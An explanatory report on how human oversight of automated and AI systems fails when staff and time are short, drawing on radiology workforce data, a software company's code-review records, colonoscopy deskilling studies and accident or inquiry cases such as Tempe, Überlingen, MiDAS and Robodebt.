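# Human oversight of automated systems when staff and time are short

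## What does overseeing an automated system involve, and how can it fail?

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person checks what the system produces or does and has the power to correct or stop it. Hospitals, banks, employment offices and software companies give people this task, often under a job title that does not mention it. A radiologist oversees a program when reading a scan on which it has marked suspect regions, and a benefits officer does so when approving a payment that a computer has calculated. The system need not use artificial intelligence, since fixed rules for sorting applications can also produce wrong results. In this report, the reviewer is whoever does the checking, and to override means to reject or replace an output, or to stop the system altogether.

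Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, so having a reviewer present is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly reserves the word "meaningful" for oversight that improves decisions rather than serving as a procedural formality (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

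### Three forms of oversight

In an accounts office, software might read suppliers' invoices and queue the payments while a clerk checks its work. The office can arrange the checking in three ways.

It can require the clerk to approve each payment with a click before the money leaves the bank. Every invoice then gets at least a glance, but the work of checking grows with the number of invoices.

It can have her monitor the system and give her the power to intervene. Each payment goes out at four o'clock unless she stops it, and she relies on a screen and warnings to decide where to look. This takes less of her time, but any payment she overlooks goes through. She may also develop alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings or approval requests after seeing many that needed no action.

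Alternatively, the office can let all payments go through and have the reviewer check a sample afterwards. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because the reviewer can still step in before an output takes effect. Checking a sample afterwards is too late to stop a payment, and errors outside the sample may never be found. If the software misreads 20 invoices in 1,000, a random sample of a tenth (the example rate in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026)) will contain two of them on average. The office can improve on this with selective review, in which a person checks only some outputs, chosen by risk, by the system's uncertainty or at random. Selective review can take place before or after payment.

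In practice, people combine these forms of oversight and add others. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents, programs that plan and carry out coding tasks by themselves. The developers watched agents at work and reviewed the code afterwards, but also restricted agents in advance and planned the work with them. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 worked for the researchers' own employer, a large technology company, but it suggests that reviewers limit their checking even in well-resourced organisations.

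### The four steps of an intervention

Suppose a supplier bills the office for £1,150 and the software reads it as £7,150. To prevent the £6,000 overpayment, the clerk has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to override the software, and act before the money leaves. Gaube and colleagues describe much the same sequence as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In their hospital example, a radiologist spots a wrong result, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report.

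The clerk can miss an error because an entry of £7,150 looks like any other in a list of 150 payments. If the screen shows only the software's reading, without the scanned page, she has nothing on it to check the figure against. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without weighing contrary evidence, makes this failure more likely. So does complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. The clerk makes a commission error if she acts on a wrong output, for example by paying the £7,150 because the software put it in the queue. She makes an omission error if the software normally warns of duplicate invoices but misses one, and she pays it twice because no warning appeared.

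She may also notice that the sum is high for this supplier but wrongly assume that a colleague placed a larger order. Checking means opening the purchase order, which takes a few minutes, and the innocent explanation is usually correct.

She may also be fairly sure of the mistake and still let the payment through. Holding a payment requires a manager's signature. Last month she held one that turned out to be correct, a wrong override, and the supplier charged a late fee. The EDPS lists the fear that the system may turn out to have been right among the reasons why people don't use their formal authority.

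Finally, she can do everything correctly and be late. She presses "hold" at five past four, and the bank received the file at four.

The clerk must succeed at all four steps, and what helps at one may be useless at another. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out four conditions for an effective reviewer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which a tired person has less of) and the motivation to do the job properly. More colleagues would give the clerk time to open the purchase order, but not the authority to hold a payment.

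### Shortage, workload and time pressure

Interpreting the evidence on oversight requires distinguishing between staff shortages, workload and time pressure, although people often use "understaffed", "overworked" and "rushed" interchangeably. A staff shortage means an organisation has too few people, or too few qualified ones. Workload is the number of cases per person. Time pressure is a limit on the time for one case.

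Suppose three clerks check 300 invoices a day and each has five hours for it. Each clerk then has 100 invoices and three minutes per invoice. If one clerk leaves, the other two have 150 invoices each and two minutes per invoice, so the shortage has raised their workload and created time pressure. If they extend their checking time to seven and a half hours, they still have three minutes per invoice, but their workload has gone up by half and they will be more tired. If the office replaces the clerk who left with a temporary worker who does not know the suppliers, the invoices and minutes per person stay the same, but the office is short of knowledge. A manager can also create time pressure without any shortage, by setting a target of one minute per invoice in a fully staffed office.

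An experiment that gives participants ten seconds per case therefore measures the effect of time pressure. It is evidence about staff shortages only if other evidence shows how much shortages cut the time per case. Review capacity is the reviewer time available in a period for checks of the required depth. Utilisation is the review time demanded in that period divided by review capacity. In the office with two clerks on normal hours, where a proper check takes three minutes, utilisation is 1.5, so the clerks must skip or shorten some checks.

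### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The concern that a person cannot simply watch over a machine is much older than current AI systems. Its best-known statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines her term more strongly, as a solution that increases the problem. Bainbridge herself claimed that automation *may* expand the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove.

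The designer she describes thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The two main ones are monitoring whether the automatic control works and taking over when it does not.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments, which test how long people can attend to a display on which very little happens. Even highly motivated people manage only about half an hour. Monitoring must therefore be left to automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to judge its decisions. She called this task impossible because,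 if the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Taking over is also hard for other reasons. Operators lose skills they do not use, along with their feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who must step in suddenly has to act on very little information. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Because something has usually already gone wrong when a person takes over, Bainbridge argued that this person needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

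Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's experiments, and it fits some kinds of oversight better than others. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which little happens, so it would not explain why a clerk who approves 150 invoices a day missed the £7,150. The paper is about badly composed jobs rather than understaffing. It comes closest to the staffing question in its conclusion, where Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. She also quoted Sinaiko's 1972 finding that people let the computer make most task-assignment decisions when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, so a heavier workload does not always make people more compliant.

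### The argument in five steps

The argument about short-staffed oversight adds a cause and a feedback loop to Bainbridge's concern. It runs as follows.

1. An organisation that lacks staff automates part of its work and thins out the checks on it.
2. The time that reviewers have for each case falls.
3. With less time, they detect a smaller share of the system's errors.
4. When they do have doubts, the cost of overriding (delay, explanations, blame if the system was right) stops them from acting.
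5. Failures that nobody detects leave no record, so nobody sees a need for more staff, and the shortage persists.

Any of these steps may be false even if the others are true. Automation could take over the easy cases and leave reviewers more time for the rest, which would make the second step false. Reviewers might miss rare errors however long they look, in which case the shortage is not the cause and hiring would not help much. The fourth step could be true without a shortage, since a well-staffed office can also punish reviewers for overriding the system.

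In real cases, the steps tend to be hard to separate. Between 2014 and 2019, the Polish employment service used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to override the result. The EDPS reports that these advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The case is compatible with the argument, but it does not show how much of the failure came from the workload and how much from the managers.

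The fifth step is the least intuitive, but arithmetic helps explain it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions such as patent offices, uses *V* for the number of outputs, *p* for the probability that an output contains an error, and *d* for the probability that a reviewer detects an error, which corresponds to the detection rate. On average, the institution observes *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*).

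Take 10,000 outputs of which 2% are wrong, so that there are always 200 errors to find.

| Detection rate | Errors caught and recorded | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 40 | 160 |

As oversight gets worse, the number of recorded errors falls. If the number drops from 160 to 100, reviewers may be catching only 50% of errors instead of 80%, or they may still be catching 80% while the system's error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.25%. A manager can't tell from the log which happened, and one who believes the second explanation has a reason to cut the number of reviewers further.

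Reluctance to override also makes the record understate errors. If reviewers notice 160 errors but act on only 120, a log of overrides will show 120, and 80 wrong outputs will go through, including 40 that reviewers noticed. When volume grows, recorded errors can rise even though reviewers catch a smaller share. If the office processes 20,000 outputs and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, recorded errors rise from 160 to 200, and missed errors rise from 40 to 200. A manager would then see a 25% increase in errors when the actual number had doubled.

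Naito expects overloaded institutions to look normal from outside, since reviewers keep approving cases and reporting how many they handle. He offers this as theory, without data. "No record" is also too strong in general, because an overpaid supplier may return the money, a patient may get worse, or a job seeker may appeal. But these signs arrive late, and often reach a different department from the one that sets the number of reviewers.

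An organisation can measure the detection rate directly by inserting known errors, called seeded errors, and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once whether they found them. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 seeded errors, their detection rate is about 50%, so if they also recorded 100 real errors, the total was roughly 200. The estimate holds only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The EDPS checklist includes such tests, along with the error detection rate as an indicator for management. But seeded errors also take up reviewers' time, which is hardest to spare when an organisation is short of reviewers.

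## Does automation adopted during staff shortages leave less time for checking?

UK radiology has both a documented shortage and widespread automation, so it is a good test of the argument's first two steps. The clinical directors of every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College calculates that the National Health Service (NHS) lacks 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists, 32% of the number it needs for safe and effective care, and that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2030 on current trends. From 2020 to 2025, the number of complex scans grew by 5.9% a year and the consultant workforce by 3.9%. These growth rates are firmer evidence than the 32%, because the College represents radiologists, campaigns for more training posts, and has refined its method over the years.

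Part of the gap is due to a lack of money. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share in 2024, even though there were about 11 applicants for each first-year training post.

Three-quarters of departments now use AI, and the census lists it among the measures they take to raise productivity. One radiologist, whose site had no administrative staff, said, "We need AI for admin tasks". The College also wants tools that free radiologists' time for patients. Staff shortages are therefore a stated reason for automating, but these figures do not show that checking has become less thorough as a result. The most common tools mark features on a scan to help a radiologist who still reads it.

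AI that interprets images has saved radiology departments little work. Among departments that use it, 13% reported a lower workload, 15% a higher one, and the rest no change. One radiologist found the software some help with strokes but complained that "it slows down my acute stroke reporting as I have to check the AI". The radiologist said it was often wrong, and the report then had to explain why. AI that helps to take the scans raised workloads more often than it lowered them, possibly because faster scanners produce more scans to read. The workload figures are based on directors' impressions over 12 months, some of them about newly installed tools, and do not include minutes per scan.

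Departments also send scans to outside companies, and 90% of directors were concerned about the extra work this creates, such as double-checking the reports. Handing work over can add to the checking even when the work goes to another radiologist. The time set aside in a typical consultant's week for training, audit and similar duties fell from eight hours in 2015 to six in 2025. The College says that overseeing an AI system takes additional consultant time.

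### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used work records to measure what census respondents could only report. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI tools and when. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

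Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not account for all of this increase, because the tools were not assigned at random. The researchers' main estimate, which removes changes common to the whole company, is 1.46 times. Whatever the cause, each reviewer's load doubled, because the company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

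The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the table applies the percentages to those numbers.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
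| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had little more attention to give, though comments are only a rough measure of depth, since a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment. Automated reviewers did much of the remaining review, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

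The company had set an output target and put no limit on spending for AI tools; it was not trying to cope with a shortage. The second step of the argument can therefore happen without the first, whenever automation makes work easier to produce and the organisation does not add reviewers at the same rate. Reviewers also did not neglect AI-written code in particular. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, it was as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

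### What a flat revert rate can hide

Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One might expect more reverts if thinner review had let more faults into the product. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer merges bad changes along with good ones.

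The revert rate suggests that few changes broke the product immediately, since developers would have had to undo any that did. The automated reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for.

But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so a flat revert rate is as ambiguous as a log of caught errors. The rate may stay flat because more of the changes are faulty while developers notice a smaller share of the faults. The organisation was reducing the attention that might show whether this was happening. Even at a constant rate, the number of reverts triples when the volume of changes triples.

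Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with faults in new AI-written code. So they checked what developers did in the week or two after merging an AI-written change. These developers were more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely, by almost the same margin, to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test cannot detect faults that a colleague repaired or that came to light a month later. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but accept that they could have missed slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

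### The time that checking takes

The software company counted merged changes and left reviewing time out of its target. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at the George Washington University School of Business, sees the same temptation in banks. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, he gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He argues that if a bank advertises the three minutes and leaves out the 11 hours, its managers will believe they have saved time and see no need to provide for checking.

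Hall also expects banks to cut the number of reviewers, because paying for both agents and people costs more: "There's always a commercial incentive to get rid of the human in the loop." That incentive would apply even to a bank with no trouble hiring. Some bankers already worry about the checking itself. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, more than chose any other answer. The survey did not measure how long bankers spend on a loan file or how much they miss.

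Experienced developers also found agent-written code difficult to review in interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Most of the 17 developers had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used software agents every day. The difficulty helps explain why some relied on the code passing tests, and the researchers expect less experienced people to struggle more. The restrictions developers set on agents in advance may prevent errors and shorten the later review, but setting them takes time that a count of finished changes does not include.

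### Whether capable reviewers become scarcer

Apart from any effect on the time available for checking, automation might reduce the number of people able to do it, either because experts lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge feared, or because beginners never learn them.

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors do without the software once they are used to it. They compared unassisted colonoscopies by 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres from before and after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of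 the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reported that the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that the fall could also reflect other trends over time, the season or differences between the patients. For example, if doctors tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the unassisted group would have had fewer to find. The statistical model adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for everything that had changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

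*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no skill loss. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was no better than their first.

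The Norwegian design is stronger because it follows the same doctors through a planned withdrawal of the software. However, three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so a doctor could have become worse at spotting those without affecting the result. This matters because much of the benefit of AI came from small adenomas in one randomised trial that Sánchez describes. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish figure, 0.69, lies outside that interval, although the two studies counted different things. A large and general loss of skill looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Neither study tested oversight directly, which would require counting how often doctors find what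 the software has missed.

The argument about beginners has less data behind it. A partner at the consultancy KPMG in India argued in Business Today that credit analysts and claims specialists learned judgment by doing junior work, making mistakes and being corrected. In the partner's view, companies often automate that work first, which removes the training that produced the people now needed as reviewers. The article is an opinion piece from a firm that advises companies on AI, and it contains no figures on how many future reviewers have gone untrained.

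One small study points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six endoscopists and reported better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and the situation differs from the one in the KPMG argument. Those who trained with AI still performed the colonoscopies while software highlighted areas on the screen, whereas a junior analyst whose employer automates credit files no longer sees the files.

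In UK radiology, four-fifths of clinical directors told the Royal College of Radiologists that the staff shortage harms training, and one radiologist had stopped teaching for lack of time. Even so, the number of doctors training in radiology grew by about 5% a year over five years. The supply of future reviewers is therefore increasing, though each may get less of a consultant's attention.

### When automation does free time

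Automation can free time for checking if a check takes less time than the original task. Suppose two clerks have 600 minutes a day between them and enter 100 invoices by hand, at six minutes each. If software reads the invoices and the clerks only check them, at three minutes each, they have 300 minutes to spare, enough to check every invoice a second time. That spare time disappears if the office doubles its load to 200 invoices a day or lets one clerk go. At 310 invoices, the two clerks have less than two minutes for each.

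In radiology, the time automation saves depends on the task. Software that reads scans saves little time if a radiologist still has to read the whole scan. Results were better for software that drafts reports, with 24% of the departments using it reporting a lower workload, but only 11% of departments had it. Savings can be larger where software replaces some of the human readings, as in a Swedish mammography trial in which reading workload fell by 44%. Managers then have to decide whether reviewers keep the saved time, which a department under a recruitment freeze could also use for plenty of other work.

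## Where have failures gone unnoticed because too few people were checking?

The radiology census and the software company's logs recorded less checking, but did not show what was missed as a result. Accident reports and public inquiries are more useful because investigators work backwards from a failure. In four such cases, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, two aircraft collided over southern Germany, and two government computer systems, in Michigan and Australia, wrongly accused people of fraud or of owing money. In each case, an organisation had left one person to do the checking or had removed the check altogether.

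More reviewers would not necessarily have prevented the harm. One way to judge is to imagine that the organisation had kept or added staff but left the screens, software, rules and managers the same. If the failure would still have happened, a lack of staff was not the main cause.

### One operator in a test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division was testing the car's software on public roads with a human operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash and the staffing decisions that preceded it.

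Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Its Tempe centre employed 254 operators, working in shifts, for 40 cars, so Uber was not obviously short of people. It chose to do more testing with the operators it had, much as the software company chose to double its output.

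The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent but did not make an emergency stop. To reduce false alarms, Uber had designed it to brake in an emergency only if that would prevent the crash entirely, and otherwise to rely on the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere with each other.

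The operator had a clear view of a lit road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react in time. But she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight on that same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

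Supervisors could check on operators by watching recordings from a camera in each car, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

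The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and taken away a safeguard.

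A second operator would probably have helped by discouraging the first from watching television. Few people would do that for a whole trip next to a colleague, and the NTSB describes the second operator partly as a reminder of the first one's duties. The second operator might still have missed the pedestrian, because the job involved taking notes and they might have been looking at a laptop when she crossed. Automatic braking might also have prevented the death, without any extra staff. When Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators per car, the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

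### One controller at two workstations

On the night of 1 July 2002, two controllers were on duty at the air traffic control centre in Zurich. At about 21:15 UTC, one of them went to rest in a lounge, out of calling distance. This was usual when traffic was light, and managers had tolerated it for years. Twenty minutes later, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a chartered Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the events in the control room in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

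Überlingen is a less direct test of human oversight than Tempe because a controller directs aircraft rather than checking a machine's outputs. At Zurich, the automated system was the backup, and it normally displayed an alert when two aircraft were on course to get too close. That night, technicians working on the system had put the radar displays into a reduced mode without this alert, and the controller did not realise this. The technicians had also disconnected the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres.

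A delayed Airbus then needed guidance into nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The controller had to handle it from a second workstation, which had a different radio frequency and screen scale, while directing all other traffic from the first. He tried to phone the airport, but the backup phone system did not work. Meanwhile, the Boeing and the Tupolev were on crossing routes at the same altitude.

The BFU estimates that the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before the controller intervened. An acoustic alarm still worked and went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

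Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, had noticed the danger in time. They received their own alert just over two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, without getting through. They had completed the first three steps of an intervention, but the rules required them to consult the responsible controller before intervening in his airspace, so they could not carry out the fourth.

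Less than a minute before the collision, the Zurich controller saw the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, which directs one crew to climb and the other to descend when their aircraft are about to collide. It directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. In this report's terms, the Tupolev's crew made a wrong override, but the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The BFU found that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also reacted. He did not know about the TCAS commands. The Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending, but a call from the Airbus overlapped with the message.

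The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late response and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS command. The systemic causes it listed included unclear rules on TCAS and managers' failure to keep every open workstation staffed at night.

A second controller would very probably have prevented this collision, since one could have watched the upper airspace while the other guided the Airbus. The BFU thought the situation called for at least one more controller. The five or six technicians and the assistant already in the room could not have filled this role because they had no training in monitoring traffic. A member of the centre's management and a system manager were also there to help with the technical work, but nobody had told the controller what their tasks were. A working visual alert would probably have prevented the collision too, even with only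 one controller.

The centre had a warning in May 2001, when two aircraft came too close together while the same controller was working alone. Investigators attributed the incident partly to an error of judgement and noted that he had no second controller to back him up. The company held a 30-minute debrief and added a distance scale to the radar screens, but controllers continued to work alone, and the scale was among the features missing on the night of the collision. According to a summary of the later trial, *B752/T154 Skyguide Uberlingen Germany 2002*, a court convicted three managers and the maintenance project leader in 2007. It acquitted four other defendants, partly because working with a single controller in light traffic had been common practice.

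### Accusations that nobody checked

Michigan and Australia removed human checks from large numbers of benefit decisions. Both also relied on averaged incomes, which can make an honest claimant look dishonest.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those months. A computer that has only her annual income divides it by 26, gets 1,000 dollars for every fortnight of the year, and treats her as having hidden 13,000 dollars of income while on benefits.

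Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was overloaded before it automated its fraud decisions. The state's auditor general found that the agency had failed to catch overpayments and fraud while handling a surge in claims during the recession. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) put the cost of mistakes and fraud at $260 million. A computer that could find fraud by itself would have appealed to such an agency, but the timing alone does not prove that this was why it automated.

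Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the agency's new system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. A state review of some of these cases found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The news outlet Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to operate without human oversight. In cases the computer decided alone, nobody at the agency could notice an error before the claimant was accused.

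The people wrongly accused of fraud did notice the errors. Local television reported on innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. In April 2016, the state's auditor found that the agency still needed to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). People who don't know why they were accused can't easily prove the accusation wrong, and their objections are the last check on a system without reviewers. The agency's director, Dale (2023), later cited the 93% error rate in a letter to the auditor general about efforts to replace MiDAS.

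A further review comes close to testing cause and effect. MiDAS had decided more than 20,000 cases alone, but staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 others that it had identified. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed the first 14,454 of these, upholding 7,582 and overturning 6,872 (47.5%).

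The share of wrong findings was 93% without staff involvement and 47.5% with it, but staff may not account for the whole difference. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, and the evidence of fraud may have been stronger in the cases they handled. Even if staff did account for all of it, almost half of the accusations they were involved in were wrong.

In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information. A reviewer who sees only the average cannot tell that anything is wrong, just as the accounts clerk cannot if her screen leaves out the scanned invoice. To find the error, someone has to get the actual pay for the weeks in question. The staff who rechecked the files in 2016 and 2017 did find errors, so people could detect them once the agency assigned them to look. More staff in the original process would have helped only if they had the time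 and the instructions to get the actual pay.

Australia's Department of Human Services used averaging on a larger scale in a scheme known as Robodebt. The department had compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records for years, but officers used to review mismatches by hand, covering about 20,000 files a year according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. Taking people out of the process allowed the department to raise as many debts in a week as it previously had in a year, and 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

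The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Debt notices based on wrong data therefore went out without review. Recipients had to correct the errors themselves, and debt collectors could contact those who did not respond.

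Keeping the reviewers would at least have slowed the scheme down. At 20,000 a year, officers would have needed about 26 years to review 526,000 cases. A manual step can therefore limit the damage even if the people doing it miss every error.

Officers instructed to accept an average as evidence would probably have approved the wrong debts, even though the averaging method contravened the Social Security Act. The failure also did not go unnoticed for long. The scheme met heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. Managers were already ignoring evidence of the problem, and more reviewers would have given them more of it.

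Commissioner Catherine Holmes said the affair illustrated how things go wrong through "venality, incompetence and cowardice", words that the Australian Government quoted in its official response. She did not list understaffing. Reports on individual responsibility were still appearing in 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford*, which covered six people referred by the Royal Commission.

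The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that welfare agency staff speak to a recipient before removing a marker on their file that identifies them as vulnerable. It also told the agency to get rid of any feature that lets a marker expire automatically. This would take staff time, but it would also make clear to staff what to find out and from whom, which a general increase in reviewers would not.

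In Tempe and Zurich, another qualified person watching the road or the radar screen could have seen the danger. But in the benefits cases, the figure in the file was misleading, so extra reviewers could have made the same mistake as the first.

| Case | Who was checking | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Would more reviewers have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | One operator, previously two | About five months with one operator | A pedestrian's death | Probably, but automatic braking might have too |
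| Überlingen | One controller at two workstations | Years of lone working at night | A mid-air collision | Very probably, if they were controllers |
| MiDAS | Nobody in over 20,000 cases, some staff involvement in about 28,000 | Late 2013 to August 2015 | Complaints, press reports and a state review | Only if they obtained the actual pay records |
| Robodebt | Nobody in the online phase | September 2016 to November 2019 | Public criticism within months | Doubtful, but they would have slowed it down |

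### Thin staffing that nobody investigates

This section includes these four cases because they all involved little or no checking. They cannot show how often understaffing leads to failure, because that would require also counting the times when it did no harm.

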